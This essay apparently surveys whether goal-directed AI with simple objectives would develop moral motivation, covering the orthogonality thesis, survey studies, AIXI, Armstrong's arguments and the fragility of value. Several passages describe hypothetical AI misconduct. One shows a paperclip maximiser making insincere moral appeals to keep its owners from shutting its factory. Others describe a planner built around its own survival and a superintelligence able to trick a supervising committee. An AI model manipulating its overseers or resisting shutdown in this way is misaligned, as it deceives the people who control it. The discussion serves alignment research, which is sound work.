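# Whether goal-directed agents with simple objectives would acquire human-style moral deliberation

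## What would it mean for a goal-directed agent to deliberate morally?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only ultimate goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In an early description of it, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, might have "something completely arbitrary" as its sole goal. If its designers mistakenly gave it the paperclip goal, it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Another arbitrary goal would serve just as well, because the example raises the general question of whether great intelligence brings with it any concern for right and wrong.

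Many people who encounter the paperclip example find it hard to believe, because they think a machine able to outwit all of humanity would surely notice that paperclips are not worth it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on keeping AI systems' goals in line with human interests, gives a typical version of this objection, in which the machine "would reflect on those goals, reject them as being stupid" and come to value all sapient life. The Cold Takes blog post *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* includes a similar question among its frequent ones, asking how a system could be "smart" enough to defeat everyone and "dumb" enough to pursue such a silly aim.

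The philosophers Vincent Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence, by definition, exceeds us in virtually every domain. Ethical reasoning is a domain, so the system must reason about ethics better than we do, including about its own goals. The mathematician Häggström (2021) rejects their conclusion in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He reports that the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors made nearly the same point to him by asking why the maximiser, for all its intelligence, can't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal.

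*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a parable by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how this confidence looks from outside. Its creatures care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. When the creatures begin to build thinking machines, most of them see no danger, because they assume that a powerful enough mind would recognize which heaps are correct and that a mind that made a heap of eight would be too stupid to threaten anyone. The human reader can see that a machine could know everything about prime numbers and take no interest in heaps. Someone who believes in objective moral truth will reply that suffering matters and heaps do not, and the parable does not refute this. But it does weaken the appeal to obviousness, because the pebble-sorters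 also find their view obvious, and can support it by pointing out that the cleverer animals on their planet make better heaps.

### How widely people share the expectation

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, measured how far ordinary people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine studies, four of them pilots, with a total of 3,895 mostly British participants, and registered each study before running it. In the main studies, participants read a short description of a hypothetical system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom and said what they expected the agent to be like.

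In one study, some participants learned that experts had judged the agent's intelligence extremely high, and others that experts had judged it very low. The description included nothing about the agent's character, but participants rated the intelligent agent as more moral. The difference in described intelligence accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors. In another study, the agent was a machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The agent began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after an advance in machine learning or, in Tom's case, a pill. Participants again expected the agent to be more moral once it was more intelligent, and the increase was 0.89 points larger for the machine than for the man on a seven-point scale.

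But someone who calls a more intelligent machine more moral may mean only that it would know more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore distinguish moral competence from moral motivation. *Moral competence* is the ability to work out what morality requires, or what people would say it requires. To assess it, they asked participants how well the agent knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes of its actions, and could justify what it did. *Moral motivation* is the readiness to act on a moral conclusion. Here they asked how much the agent cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has.

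On that definition, it is reasonable to expect greater intelligence to raise competence, but much harder to justify expecting it to raise motivation. Participants expected both. Described intelligence accounted for about 50 per cent of the remaining variation in competence ratings and 16 per cent in motivation ratings. When the agent's intelligence increased partway through the description, expected motivation rose by a standardised effect of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked directly what the breakthrough itself would change, and participants again expected both to increase, this time equally for the human and the AI.

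The motivation result may be somewhat weaker than it looks. Readers might think a very unintelligent OmegaAI couldn't be concerned about anything, so part of the rise would reflect a belief that smarter versions have concerns at all, rather than a belief that their concerns are kind. The fairness question also mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which can describe something without motives. Still, participants credited the more intelligent agent with better intentions, even though the definition of intelligence they were given applied equally well to agents with harmful aims.

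Participants trusted OmegaAI more when it was more intelligent, but their ratings of its danger did not change in some studies, fell slightly in one and rose in the last. Myers and Everett suspect that people make two inferences with opposite effects on these ratings, that a more intelligent machine would have better intentions and that it could do more harm.

Myers and Everett point out that none of this bears on whether the expectation is true. They also grant that, among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to developers' safety training. If so, people who infer good character from intelligence will often be right about current products, but the inference would be unreliable for a capable system that hadn't received that training.

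### Goals, final and instrumental

To say what the maximiser would have to acquire, one needs a slightly more exact picture of what it already has. A *goal-directed agent* is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to bring about some outcome. Its *utility function* is the rule that scores the outcomes. Since the agent can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, it takes the score of each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

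EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest.

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an example in which your sister has pneumonia. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. If her survival scores 1 and her death 0, giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. Her survival is a *final goal*, something you want for its own sake. Giving her penicillin is an *instrumental goal*, something you want because it helps achieve the final one. In ordinary speech you "want" both, and the difference shows only when your beliefs change. If you learned that penicillin would kill her, you would fight to keep it from her, and you would want her to live as much as before. New facts change the probabilities in the formula but not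 the scores.

A paperclip maximiser works by the same formula, with U(outcome) equal to the number of paperclips in that outcome. This is a *simple objective*, a goal with a short specification. Steel, electricity and the goodwill of its owners have only instrumental value for the maximiser. Saying that it "wants" paperclips means that its scoring rule ranks outcomes with more paperclips higher, and does not imply that it has feelings.

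On this picture, intelligence belongs to the parts of the agent that work out how to achieve its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the word to mean general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A more intelligent agent estimates probabilities better and searches through more actions. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal.

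### Three things an agent might acquire

"Acquiring moral deliberation" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about paperclip maximisers often slide from one to another.

An agent might learn to predict and produce moral arguments. It would know that people condemn broken promises, which excuses they accept, and how a careful philosopher would defend or attack a given act. There is little reason to doubt that a very intelligent maximiser would have this moral competence, since an agent that plans on a large scale has to understand people's moral opinions. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers.

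A goal-directed agent might also use moral arguments as a tool, as part of the general policy that Arbital describes as "Pretend to be nice (for now)". Suppose that a paperclip maximiser runs a factory that its owners are thinking of shutting down. The factory will make a million paperclips if it survives and none if it closes. The maximiser puts the chance of survival at 0.5 if it keeps quiet and at 0.9 if it reminds the owners what closure would do to the workers and their families. The expected scores are 500,000 and 900,000 paperclips, so it makes the appeal. The argument may be sound, because closing the factory may really wrong the workers, but its soundness affects the maximiser's calculation only so far as sound arguments persuade owners. If the owners next propose to double production by dismissing the entire workforce, the same agent will argue for the dismissals on grounds of efficiency.

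Moral deliberation in the full sense is reasoning about what to do from considerations such as fairness, duty and the interests of others, where the conclusion can change the reasoner's final goals. In the expected-utility formula, a moral argument would have to change the scores the agent gives to outcomes as well as the probabilities. An agent designed to care about fairness from the start would already have moral motivation, so the puzzle concerns an agent that began with a goal such as making paperclips.

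The maximiser can have the first two abilities to any degree without the third. It can follow the argument that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, find no flaw in it, and believe the conclusion. That belief will help it predict who will resist and what they will say. But it will not lower the maximiser's score for a world with more paperclips and fewer people, because the scoring rule counts only paperclips. Dung makes the same distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, arguing that a superintelligence might be better than anyone else at writing ethics papers, yet have no motive to do what they recommend if its only final goal is paperclips.

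Some humans may be a little like this. Myers and Everett mention highly intelligent psychopaths, who may understand moral norms quite well without feeling moved to follow them. But Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton uses evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other.

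The argument from the paperclip maximiser rests partly on stipulation. Häggström told Lindenfors that if an AI gave up paperclips for ecosystems because it saw that they were worthier, it would show that it had never been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". This is correct as a point about definitions, but it doesn't tell us how likely someone who sets out to build a paperclip maximiser is to end up with the other kind of agent. It is also not obvious that an advanced AI would have a single clear scoring rule. Humans seem not to. We have what Bostrom calls a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of competing drives and ideals, often with no identifiable top goal, and he allows that conclusions about agents with a definite goal need not hold for us. When somebody gives up meat after reading an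 argument, it can be hard even for that person to say whether the argument created a new final goal or showed what an old one required.

So the question is whether anything would motivate an agent with a simple objective to act morally once it can reason competently about morality. There are four main candidates. First, there may be moral facts that an intelligent enough agent would discover and could not grasp without caring about. Second, an agent that can examine any of its beliefs or plans might also examine the goal its plans serve, and revise it. Third, moral constraints might benefit the agent, since one whose partners can inspect its goals may get better deals, as Bostrom notes, by really coming to value keeping its word. Fourth, the process that made the agent might instil morality along with intelligence, as natural selection seems to have done in humans and as developers now try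 to do through training.

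## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what does it leave open?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less every combination of intelligence and final goals is possible. Bostrom chose the word "orthogonal", which means at right angles, in 2012 because he pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist, and a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

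Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting and planning, so the thesis does not cover everything people mean by "rational". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. This man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at working out what will happen and how to get what he wants. Someone who thinks it irrational to want only paperclips can therefore accept the thesis, as long as they grant that an agent could plan well for an irrational end.

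This may seem to make the thesis true by definition. Some philosophers prefer a more demanding notion of intelligence, on which an agent with absurd ends doesn't fully qualify. Yudkowsky replies in Arbital that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, its power doesn't depend on whether we call it intelligent. That seems right if we want to know how such a machine would behave. But a definition can't establish that planning skill and final goals vary independently in minds that could exist, so Bostrom and his allies need arguments for that claim.

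One source of support for the orthogonality thesis is David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could believe any moral claim without being motivated to act on it. Bostrom doesn't rely on this view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so different from humans that it has nothing corresponding to a human belief or desire.

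### A weak form and a strong form

Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" leaves unclear how well the stranger agents on the graph would function. On Arbital, Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips, since an agent could work out how to make them.

According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, an agent need be no more complicated, twisted or inefficient than its goal requires, and the only difficulty it must face is finding actions that achieve the goal. Someone who expects intelligence to bring morality could accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible but reject the strong form. They could argue that such an agent would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless its goal is, and that the blind spot might damage its thinking about other things, so that it would always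 lose to saner minds.

Some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the whole universe, to equal zero as often as possible. Nobody has any idea how to bring that about, so no agent would be good at it. An agent that wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd can't succeed. Making paperclips is easy by comparison. Yudkowsky also doesn't treat the strong form of the thesis as true by definition. He would count it as evidence against the thesis if an agent had some special trouble keeping its goal, or designing a successor that shared it, and this trouble arose for every goal except kindness to all sapient life.

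*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses *strong* and *weak* differently. Its strong thesis is that an intelligence level and a goal are compatible in every environment, and its weak thesis is that they are compatible in at least one. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they count only against the strong thesis. From here on, both words have Yudkowsky's meaning.

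### The size of the space of possible minds

The oldest argument for the thesis is that there are so many possible minds. Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains had the same layered cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters, so their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind could differ from theirs much more than an alien's would, since an alien would have evolved and would probably have some motives to do with food, injury or offspring.

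Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds. Each one is a chance for the claim that *some* mind has a given property to be right, and for the claim that *no* mind has it to be wrong.

The same reasoning would equally show that there are brilliant minds with any property, such as believing that 2 + 2 = 5, or preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. One sceptic who commented on the Arbital entry compared it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. There are infinitely many, but a theorem proves that none of them does. Perhaps an undiscovered theorem likewise rules out brilliant minds with monstrous goals.

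Yudkowsky largely concedes the point. He thinks the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis for someone who already doubts it, and that its proper use is to break the habit of imagining AI as a new kind of person and asking what "it" will want.

### The aliens who pay for paperclips

A better argument starts from human planning. If aliens credibly offered you a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip you made, you would not find the task especially puzzling. You would ask how many paperclips a given plan would yield and look for plans that yield a lot. You would also remember to eat, and you might spend years on metallurgy first because you could see that doing so would let you make more paperclips in the end.

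An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, with no aliens paying it, has to answer the same questions, and the answers don't depend on who is asking or why. The payment gave you a motive but no knowledge of wire or furnaces. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that an agent that simply wants paperclips could make them at least as well as you, or a superintelligent version of you, could for pay.

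An agent that cares only about paperclips would still study electromagnetism if it planned well enough to see that doing so would help it make more paperclips in the long run. A natural objection is that the agent would lack curiosity, so it would never study the subject for fun and would miss whatever that might have taught it. But this objection assumes that the knowledge would be useful for making paperclips, and an agent at least as good at planning as the person objecting would recognize that too.

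If anything, the comparison understates what the maximiser could do, because a paid human would have scruples and would probably turn down a plan that killed a village, however many paperclips it promised. But the person the aliens hire has a whole human mind, with human purposes underlying the paperclip project, so the argument does not establish that anyone could build a working mind whose most basic purpose is making paperclips. A specification of such a mind would help to establish that.

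### A formula with a replaceable goal

Theorists of AI can write such a specification down, at least for an agent with unlimited computing power. It is the expected-utility formula again, with a whole policy in place of a single action:

π* = argmax over π of Σ P(h | π) × U(h)

A policy, π, is a rule that fixes what the agent will do after anything it might observe. A history, h, is a full record of the agent's actions and observations. The agent predicts using P(h | π), the probability of a history if it follows a given policy. P contains everything the agent knows about how the world works. The agent's goal is U(h), the score it gives to each history. "Argmax" is the search, in which the agent works out the expected score of every policy and picks the policy with the highest, π*.

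Imagine an agent that manages a factory and has only two policies to choose from.

| Policy | Predicted results | Expected score if U is the number of paperclips | Expected score if U is minus the number of people who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the furnaces all night | 0.8 chance of 1,000 paperclips and 40 people ill from the smoke; 0.2 chance of a breakdown, with 200 paperclips and nobody ill | 840 | −32 |
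| Stop at dusk | 600 paperclips and nobody ill | 600 | 0 |

With the paperclip goal the agent runs the furnaces all night, and with the health goal it stops at dusk. With either goal, it needs the same understanding of furnaces, smoke and lungs to fill in the column of predictions, and it does the same multiplying, adding and comparing. Somebody could swap one U for the other without changing anything else, and the agent would be exactly as intelligent. The paperclip agent's predictions include the forty sick people, but its U gives them no weight.

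The separation is less clean for an agent with limited time, which can't predict everything and has to choose what to investigate. Yudkowsky grants that this choice depends on the goal, so a paperclip agent might never learn about lungs. But he argues that most of what is worth knowing, such as physics or how people will react, is useful for almost any large goal, so agents with different goals would still study much the same things.

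The best-known formula of this type is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's predictions combine every environment that a computer program could describe, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that needs ten more bits than another therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on the weighted average of all these environments, although some agents can do better than AIXI in particular ones.

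AIXI doesn't quite have a replaceable goal, because it maximises an external reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove this restriction. They keep AIXI's weighted mixture of environments, which doesn't depend on utility, and let the user supply the utility function. They prove that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future have a negligible effect on utility.

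They give an example to show why some such condition is needed. An agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t yields a utility of 1 − 1/t, which is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Never pressing it yields 0. The agent would always do better to press one step later than planned, so no policy is best. A plain count of all the paperclips made over an endless future also breaks the condition, since the total might grow forever, but a count that gives steadily less weight to later paperclips can satisfy it. The utility function also has to score the agent's record of actions and observations, so paperclips that leave no trace in that record can't affect the score.

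These restrictions on U have nothing to do with morality. A discounted count of observed paperclips satisfies them, and so does a discounted measure of observed happiness.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody could run the AIXI formula. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, because it is "only limit-computable". Roughly, a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

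One counterexample, even an impractical one, is enough to refute the claim that *every possible* sufficiently intelligent mind must come to value sapient life. A claim only about minds that could fit inside the universe is harder to refute, because the counterexample must fit too. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has given a reason to expect workable agent designs to exist for benevolent goals but not for paperclips. According to Arbital, as of early 2017 the most advanced designs for agents that can reason about themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered, or about four billion steps at size 5 and eighteen billion billion at size 6. All of those designs worked with any choice of utility function. An opponent would have to predict that every shortcut that makes such a design practical will work for kindness and fail for paperclips.

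The AI researcher Paul Christiano is less confident. In his comments on the Arbital entry, he calls the case of unbounded agents the only robust argument for the thesis, and points out that we can't draw conclusions about efficiency from it. A large mind might contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread themselves instead of serving the overall goal. Keeping them in check would take effort, and an agent that only wanted more influence might need less of it. Alternatively, the middle levels of a complex system might have to be organised around its particular goal, so that a complicated goal would take more effort to pursue than a simple one.

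Yudkowsky proposed that the orthogonality thesis would hold if a paperclip maximiser could be 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano estimated how much a 5 per cent handicap might matter in a race between two projects, where luck typically doubles or halves a project's productivity. The handicapped project would still win about 48 per cent of the time. He calls a loss of that order "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic".

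Christiano's doubts about the strong form of the orthogonality thesis count against the hope that intelligence will bring morality. He thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that a powerful agent can't hold efficiently. If the strong form fails in the way he fears, a simple objective will be easier to keep than human values.

The formula also puts the agent outside its environment, where nothing it does can alter its own workings. A real machine might be able to rewrite its code, including its U. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a formal agent that can change itself in any way at any time. It proves that, whatever the agent's original goal, if the agent foresees what a change will do and judges the future by its current U, it will make only changes that leave its behaviour just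 as good by that U. The paper also describes an agent that judges each future by the U it will have by then, and so does best by giving itself a U that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Such an agent would drop its paperclip goal, but for a goal that any outcome satisfies, and nothing in the model makes it start to care about people.

### Armstrong's case

All of this concerns agents with a separate, labelled utility function, which many designs lack. You can't open up a human brain or a neural network and swap the goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong aimed to defend the thesis for agents without a separate utility function too. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he said he was writing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality, and that he would be satisfied if people with this instinct had to argue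 for it.

Armstrong begins by admitting that the orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Other goals are cripplingly complex, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time it checks. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He does not claim that an agent's goals and intelligence could vary freely over its lifetime.

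Armstrong first moves from ideal agents to ones that could physically exist. He supposes that an agent like AIXI, which would need impossible resources, has the task of designing a machine that could run in our world and would pursue some goal G. If it could succeed, then an efficient real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though the designer is not. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore hold that for some G the designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail to build such a machine even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive, and that no training by reward or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Finally, they must hold that a rich and determined society could not even achieve G by its own efforts, which seems to Armstrong to contradict everything we know about human nature.

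The list is less overwhelming than it looks because, as he says, the other claims all follow from denying that an efficient agent with goal G can exist. The claim about a determined society also depends on his loose definition of a goal, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A society that makes paperclips under threat would count as having that goal. A believer in moral convergence can reply that this society doesn't *ultimately* want paperclips, and that the dispute was about ultimate wants.

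Armstrong offers a partial answer for human-level AIs that people might build. People already have an enormous range of final goals, and he assumes that if anyone has ever had a goal, we could build an AI that shares it, if only by copying that person's brain. People also pursue an even wider range of goals as means to other ends, such as avoiding a threat or earning a wage. He therefore proposes a machine with a built-in threat. One part does the planning, and its overriding goal is to survive. Another part, which needn't be clever, measures progress towards G and erases the planner if there isn't enough. G is not the planner's final goal, but the whole machine pursues G relentlessly with human-level intelligence, so the distinction would matter little to anyone in its way.

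Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI, because such a system would come from training or self-improvement rather than being written from scratch, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He distinguishes two versions of this objection. *Incompleteness* is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we design could have. *Convergence* is the claim that every superintelligence we design would end up with one of a small set of goals. People who expect machines to become moral need convergence to be true, and it is much harder to believe. Suppose some criminals build a superintelligence to help them steal and, knowing that such systems are said to turn virtuous, try everything they can think of to prevent it. Convergence implies that they would fail, as would nearly everyone else with a goal outside the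 small set. It also implies that all these failures would lead to the same small set of goals, although engineering mistakes usually have varied results.

Armstrong's most interesting argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world, and answers them accurately. A human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips could think of some possible actions, ask the Oracle what each would lead to, and take the one that leads to the most paperclips. Armstrong counts the combination as a superintelligence with a paperclip goal, so an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to say that Oracles are impossible. That position is hard to defend, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions to choose well itself.

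But the combination may be weaker than he suggests. A human-level AI can ask the Oracle only about plans it can think of, and it might never think of the best ones. If it asks the Oracle to propose plans, the Oracle is no longer just predicting, and an opponent could argue that anything so good at planning would have its own goals. Some of his other arguments are even easier to resist. In one, a committee of human-level AIs keeps a superintelligence working towards G, but he concedes that the committee could not control a mind clever enough to trick or seduce all its members.

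Armstrong does not claim to prove the thesis for agents that people could build. He defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on such agents' final goals, and he finds it plausible that some types of goal will prove unreachable. His arguments considerably weaken the idea that all superintelligences would arrive at the same morality, but they are less effective against the idea that sizeable ranges of combinations of intelligence and final goals are impossible.

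### What does not follow from the thesis

The thesis concerns which agents could exist, so it does not imply that all goals are equally likely. Bostrom adds that a logically possible agent may still be hard to make. An AI's goals will depend on who builds it and how, and one copied from a human brain may well inherit that person's motives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, the objective moral good or anything else in particular.

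The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but critics sometimes respond with claims about which ones evolution tends to produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because an organism learns what it needs to know to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but other combinations of intelligence and goals could still be possible. If every process able to produce intelligence had a similar tendency, that would matter a great deal in practice, though a tendency to value one's own survival falls some way short of morality.

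Not every agent design can hold every goal. AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on its computing time and program length, can only pursue goals that are direct functions of its own sense data, such as a reward signal. Arbital notes that it would not be easy to give it the goal of increasing the number of diamonds in the world. Some agents might also have goals that shift as they become more intelligent. The thesis claims only that each goal has at least one workable design, so it cannot show that a particular system's goals will stay the same as its abilities grow.

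The thesis also allows moral competence to depend on intelligence. In Bostrom's graph, final goals vary independently of intelligence, but moral knowledge is not a final goal, so a more intelligent maximiser will probably know more about morality.

The thesis is also compatible with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip maximiser considers only questions of fact, such as how many paperclips each plan would produce, and never what it ought to do. If it melts down a hospital for wire, it isn't disagreeing with us about the worth of hospitals, so its behaviour is no evidence about whether they have worth. Bostrom goes further and allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, since an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Häggström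 argues that moral truth would make a superintelligence behave well only if three conditions held, all of which philosophers dispute: the truth exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it would compel the agent to act on it.

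## How small is the region of possible goals that contains human values?

The orthogonality thesis allows paperclip maximisers to exist, but it doesn't settle how hard it would be to build something better. If a good goal could be described about as briefly as the paperclip goal, designers might hit on one easily, and so might an agent whose goal drifted. *Complexity of value* is the claim that human values have no short description. Arbital's *Complexity of value* presents this as a further claim, which someone could reject while accepting the orthogonality thesis. The claim does not require machines to be naturally hostile to us, only that niceness takes a lot of work to specify.

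Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The first million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can print them, but a million rolls of a fair die almost certainly have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them. If human values are complex in this sense, a program that ranks outcomes as we would must contain many facts that no simple rule generates.

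One reason to think the region is small is that people value many things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena listed life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and good reputation, among others. Arbital argues that shortening the list, for instance by treating freedom as only a means to happiness, works only for an agent with little power. An agent that cared only about happiness and could make only small changes might give people a bit more freedom, since that often makes them a bit happier. If it could do almost anything, it would have better options, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would play no part in them.

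Happiness is not simple either. Arbital describes a hypothetical programmer who tries to tell an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a human in a simulated world. The programmer explains that friendships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each of the programmer's answers contains something the AI couldn't have worked out from the previous ones.

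Arbital contrasts morality with factual reasoning. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, yet their descendants discovered general relativity. This was possible because factual reasoning has a compact core, roughly, to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and anyone who has enough of that core can apply it to new questions. If morality has no such core, a machine that handles a varied set of moral problems well may still fail at the next one. There would also be no reason to expect a machine good at chemistry and engineering to become good at ethics as a by-product, at least until it studied people.

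Arbital also offers a general reason to expect that attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle will fail. There are 2 to the power of 8,000 strings of 1,000 bytes, and far fewer programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2 to the power of 79 can be produced by a program that short. But this argument is about random strings, and human values are not random. The positions of the planets also looked complicated until somebody found the laws behind them. Arbital allows that a very short program might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produced something like us. Such a program would need an absurdly large amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species, so Arbital restricts its claim to specifications that somebody could acceptably use. The poor record of the reductions people have tried,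 from Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure onwards, is better evidence that such attempts will fail.

### What happens if one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a rough description of human values would often not be good enough, so the length of a full description matters. He imagines a mind with almost all of human morality but no boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind has the right feelings but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether this last case is possible. He thinks that more than one such omission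 would be disastrous, though not every one. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most damage.

Whether a missing value ruins everything depends on how the values combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients and an agent has 100 units of resources to divide among them. Its utility function omits one ingredient, so it spends nothing on that one and about 11.1 units on each of the others. If the worth of the future is the ten amounts multiplied together, the result is worth nothing. If it is the sum of their square roots, so that each ingredient counts separately with diminishing returns, the agent scores 30, about 5 per cent less than the 31.6 from an even division. Consciousness is plausibly a value that should be multiplied, since happiness and friendship may be worth nothing if nobody experiences them. Adventure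 may be more like a value that should be added. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because he chose values of the first type, but they don't show how many of our values are of that type.

Yudkowsky argues that most agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found. He is answering a common objection to the boredom case, that any intelligent agent would have to become bored because trying new things is how one finds better ways to reach a goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a million turns left and knows of an experience that its utility function scores at 99.99 out of 100, while untried experiences score 50 on average. A perfect experience would score only 0.01 more per turn, so finding one could gain the agent at most 10,000 points in all, and each turn of searching loses about 50. At most about 200 turns of search could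 be worthwhile, and the agent would spend the rest repeating the best experience it had found. If its surroundings changed or it had clever rivals, it would have to keep learning for longer, but it would still value novelty only as a means to its goal.

This is why Yudkowsky doubts that a paperclip maximiser would acquire human values. He says they will not "appear from nowhere" to overrule its utility function. Even if the maximiser acquired a few of them, that would be little comfort.

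### Whether other humans' values miss the target too

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, looks for a general argument that value is fragile. He notes an objection from Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special cases of values slightly different from human ones. The best general argument Carlsmith knows is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize hard for it. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one among familiar outcomes. But a very powerful agent searches a far larger space, including outcomes nobody has seen, and the two functions may not agree there. The outcome that scores best by the wrong function would then be no better, by the right one, than an outcome picked at random. He does not consider this argument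 conclusive, because somebody would still have to show when and why the agreement breaks down.

But if the argument is good, Carlsmith can't see why it should apply only to machines, since humans' values also differ. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, and some see nothing wrong with a life of bliss inside an experience machine. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost their value. If these friends would still hold their views after reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

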